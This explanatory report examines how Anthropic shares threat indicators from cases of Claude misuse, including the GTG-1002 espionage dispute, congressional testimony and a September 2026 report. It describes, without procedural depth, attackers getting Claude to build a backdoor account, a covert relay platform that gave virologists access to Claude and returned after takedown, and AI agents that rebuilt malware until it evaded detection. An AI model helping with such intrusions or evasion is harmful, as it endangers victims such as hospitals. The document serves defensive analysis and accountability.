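Bans and classifiers only restrict the use of Claude, and an intruder who used Claude may still be inside a victim's network. Suppose Anthropic learns the IP address of a server to which an intruder has been sending stolen files, and gives the address to a hospital. The hospital's security team searches three months of firewall records and finds that one of its machines sent two gigabytes to that address. The team disconnects the machine, works out which files the intruder took, replaces the passwords stored on the machine and blocks the address.

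If the hospital's search finds nothing, the intruder may still have used other addresses. A match may also come from harmless traffic, because many customers of a hosting company or VPN may share an address.

### Who can act on a finding

Anthropic could privately send the address of an intruder's server to chosen companies, which could then search for and block it without alerting the intruder, but everyone else would stay unprotected. If Anthropic published the address, every hospital could use it, but the intruder could also see it and switch servers the same day.

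A notice to a victim can be much more specific than an indicator. Anthropic could tell the hospital which server the intruder entered and which passwords Claude had extracted, details it couldn't safely publish. A report to an authority such as the FBI can lead to arrests or seized servers, but the authority decides what happens next and may keep the matter confidential for months, even from the victim.

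Anthropic also receives indicators and tips from others. It found the North Korean IT workers' accounts through public reporting, then found more through private sharing partnerships. An independent researcher led it to the romance-scam bot. In 2026, OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to OpenAI's platform after an earlier removal. Anthropic investigated and found a Claude account being used to write political posts for Kenya in batches of 50. Companies can use tips like this to catch people who move to another company's model after a ban.

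### Partners, authorities and other unnamed recipients

Anthropic described the recipients differently in the full report and the blog post it published on 27 August 2025. The table compares the wording.

| Case | Full report | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Data extortion | "technical indicators" shared with "key partners" | "technical indicators" shared with "relevant authorities" |
| North Korean IT workers | No mention of sharing | "our findings" shared with "the relevant authorities" |
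| Ransomware seller | No mention of sharing | "alerted our partners" |
| Vietnamese infrastructure | "intelligence" shared with "relevant authorities" | No mention of sharing |

Both descriptions of the extortion case can be true, since Anthropic may have told companies as well as authorities, or may count some authorities as partners. The wording also sometimes leaves unclear what Anthropic shared. Recipients can search for "technical indicators", but "findings" could be anything from a list of email addresses to a two-page summary. Partners whom Anthropic "alerted" about the ransomware seller may have learned only that the seller existed.

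Anthropic named no recipient in either document. In the Vietnamese case, it didn't say which country's "relevant authorities" it meant. The American government might want to track the Chinese group, but Vietnam's government would be better placed to help the telecommunications companies. In the blog post, Anthropic also called the operation "an attempt to compromise" Vietnamese telecommunications, although it had judged in the full report that the intruder appeared to have succeeded. A telecommunications company reading only the blog post would have had less reason to search its network.

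Anthropic could have said how many companies and national authorities it contacted, and how soon, without identifying any of them. Keeping their names private can be reasonable, because a partner may not want criminals to know it is helping, and an authority may ask for silence during an investigation.

### The dispute over the espionage report

In November 2025, Anthropic published a 13-page report on the espionage group GTG-1002 with no IP addresses, domains or file hashes (digital fingerprints of files). Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, and others objected that defenders therefore couldn't check their own networks. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted more detail.

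The Stack, a technology news site, collected similar complaints. A security consultant known as Kostas T summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". Another specialist, djnn, argued that the main purpose of such a report is to help others find the attack on their own systems. Such a report would normally include domains, file hashes, the attackers' tools and advice for defenders. Anthropic had described the tools only by type, such as "network scanners" and "password crackers".

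Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators "within private circles" and hadn't intended them for the public. His reply answers the charge that Anthropic gave defenders nothing, but not Beaumont's objection, because organisations outside those circles still had no indicators to search for.

Keeping the indicators secret probably had some value. A published list would have shown the group which of its servers Anthropic had identified, and server addresses or file names can reveal who the victims are. But by 13 November, about seven weeks had passed since the end of Anthropic's ten-day response. The group already knew it had lost its accounts, even if it didn't know how much Anthropic had seen.

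A public list might also have been less useful than the critics hoped. The group relied mostly on open-source tools that professional security testers use, so hashes of those tools would have matched a lot of legitimate work. The group also hid its location behind its own network, and addresses in such a network can change often.

Even old indicators can help, because defenders can search old records for them. Anthropic found evidence that GTG-1002 handed its access to other teams for longer operations, and described Claude creating a backdoor account in a victim's database, so some intruders may have kept their access after the bans. If GTG-1002 also attacked other organisations from the same servers without using Claude, Anthropic couldn't have known to notify them, but a published list of indicators might have reached them.

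The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier about another group with suspected links to China. Volexity also believed that the group it studied used AI, but unlike Anthropic, it published indicators. The comparison is a little unfair, since a firm that investigates break-ins can collect evidence from victims' networks that an AI company never sees. Still, Volexity's report shows that a company can publish indicators even when it suspects a foreign government is involved. Anthropic could have shared everything privately in September and published the less sensitive indicators in November, which would have answered much of the criticism with little apparent downside.

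Anthropic published some identifiers in its August 2025 report, including the ransomware seller's dark-web and email addresses and the Telegram name of the romance-scam bot. These details help investigators and platforms more than they help a hospital, whose computers are unlikely to have connected to a ransomware seller's site.

The same report has some weaker clues. The seller's ransomware added ".enc" to the names of files it locked, but a victim would see that only after the files were locked. In the extortion case, the intruder disguised malicious programs as Microsoft developer tools, with names such as MSBuild.exe. A security team could look for those names in unusual folders, but the genuine programs would cause many false alarms.

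### Anthropic's account in Congress

On 26 November 2025, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) sent a letter asking Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify. The committee's chairman and two subcommittee chairmen wrote that Anthropic had "reportedly" notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. Their footnotes for these claims lead back to Anthropic's own report, so the letter does not independently confirm either one.

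Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, appeared at the hearing on 17 December. The hearing transcript published by the U.S. Congress contains the most detailed account of who received information about GTG-1002. In his written statement, Graham said Anthropic's partners included other leading AI companies with which it had "threat-sharing agreements". He also said Anthropic had been able to share information about the threat with the US government. In November, Anthropic had mentioned only "industry partners" and "relevant authorities".

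In one passage of his written statement, Graham said Anthropic "shared" the indicators with partners. In another, he said it "took steps to share" them, which could describe an effort still under way. He didn't name any of the AI companies in either passage.

Graham was also more specific about timing than the November report. He said Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the group's "first confirmed offensive activity". The group may have prepared for longer or carried out earlier attacks that Anthropic couldn't confirm. Anthropic notified affected organisations over the ten days after detection, so one attacked at the start might have waited up to three and a half weeks for a warning.

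Members of the committee asked about the government's role. Josh Brecheen asked which part of the Department of Homeland Security he should thank for working with Anthropic. Graham replied that he wasn't an expert on the department's components and offered to follow up. When Dale Strong asked what the department and CISA could see of such incidents, Graham said he wasn't familiar with the specifics.

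Anthropic may still have told CISA, since Graham runs a research team and may not have known whom the investigators had called. But he didn't name a specific office that the committee could ask when the warning arrived or what the government did with it. Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, so his testimony deserves more weight than a blog post, but it is still Anthropic's account of its own conduct. A statement from another AI company, a government agency or one of the affected organisations would be much stronger evidence.

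Graham called for "stronger channels" between AI companies and the government. When asked whether he was comfortable with the rate of sharing, he replied, "It should always happen faster and more."

### The 2015 information-sharing law

The hearing also dealt with the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over sharing indicators with one another or with the federal government, and it lets competitors exchange indicators without breaching antitrust law. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

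The antitrust protection matters for agreements like those Graham described because Anthropic and the other leading AI companies are direct competitors. But the Act doesn't require Anthropic to share indicators, and a company that does share them doesn't have to tell the public.

The Act also fits some of Anthropic's cases better than others. An IP address used in a break-in is clearly the kind of information Congress meant the Act to cover. A list of fake political commentators or dating profiles is less closely connected to cybersecurity and contains more personal information, some of which may be about real people.

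At the time of the hearing, the Act was due to expire on 30 January 2026. Michael Coates, a former head of security at Twitter, called a long-term renewal "critical", and Royal Hansen of Google also supported one. If the Act expired, companies could no longer count on the same protection for new sharing, and their lawyers would probably be more cautious, though expiry wouldn't make sharing illegal.

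Hansen also wanted more sharing through organisations that pass warnings within a single industry, such as health care or energy. Coates pointed out in his written statement that hospitals, schools and small businesses often rely on slow or manual security processes. Few are likely to have an agreement with an AI company, but many could receive its indicators through an industry group.

### Indicators in the September 2026 report

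Anthropic published far more indicators in its September 2026 report. Of the report's 43 cases, 17 include a list that Anthropic labelled as indicators or that gives details such as an attacker's addresses and websites. This count excludes a list of media outlets linked to one propaganda operation, and lists of hashtags and unused fake accounts in a surveillance case.

| Area | Cases | Cases with indicators |
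|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | 6 | 5 |
| Influence operations | 9 | 6 |
| Surveillance | 10 | 5 |
| Scams and fraud | 1 | 1 |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | 0 |
| Biological misuse | 5 | 0 |
| Copying Claude's abilities (distillation) | 6 | 0 |

Anthropic used the word "indicator" loosely, so the 17 lists differ in usefulness. For a China-based network of deceptive dating apps, it published several domains, two app package names and an IP address with the month it observed the address. The date helps because an address may later pass to someone harmless. For a Chinese operation that compiled files on religious leaders, the "indicators" were categories of targets, features of document templates and typical state-security vocabulary. A hospital couldn't search its firewall for those, but another AI company might recognise them in its users' prompts.

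Anthropic also combined publication with private sharing. It published a sample of about 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency and said the full list was "available separately". In the dating-app case, it gave Apple and Google the identities of the app publishers and details of how the apps got past store reviews. This claim is easier to check than any of the sharing claims from August 2025 because it names the recipients, so a journalist can ask them whether they received the information.

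In the biological cases, Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries. It said that the people involved were working scientists, that it wasn't alleging any intent to harm, and that identifying them could put them in danger. Anthropic told authorities and other affected AI companies about one platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude. It also worked with partners to take down the platform's relay networks, but the operator was back within days.

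The report describes far fewer notices to victims than bans. In the ShinyHunters case, Anthropic said it had "engaged" victims as well as authorities and partners. It didn't mention contacting users of the dating apps, where at least 25,000 people had talked to AI personas within two weeks. Some of them had disclosed serious illness or acute distress. Anthropic may not have had their contact details, but the app stores or the authorities might have been able to reach them.

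Warning the targets of surveillance is even harder. One Chinese actor used Claude to name ten private citizens for police "control", and a message from an American company could have put them in greater danger. Anthropic also cannot safely rely on local authorities when the surveillance system is for the state's own intelligence service, as in a case from Mali. Publishing the findings can warn well-known targets. Anthropic named "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", an account that shares censored news from China, as one that the police had monitored.

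Researchers may be able to check one of the cyber cases by comparing Anthropic's technical details with Microsoft's. A Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers, where it prepared malware for the guests' devices. Anthropic noted that Microsoft had reported on the same method in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft published two months before Anthropic, so it can't have relied on Anthropic's public report, although the companies may have exchanged information privately. If Microsoft listed the same servers from its own evidence, that would support Anthropic's description of the attack, though not its claims about whom it told.

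GTG-20006 also shows how quickly some indicators can lose their value. The group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, then modify and rebuild the files until they were no longer detected. Each rebuilt file has a new hash, so a hospital searching for the old hash would miss it. Defenders would do better to look for behaviour that is harder to change, such as adding an unfamiliar device to an employee's email account, which the group did automatically to keep its access.
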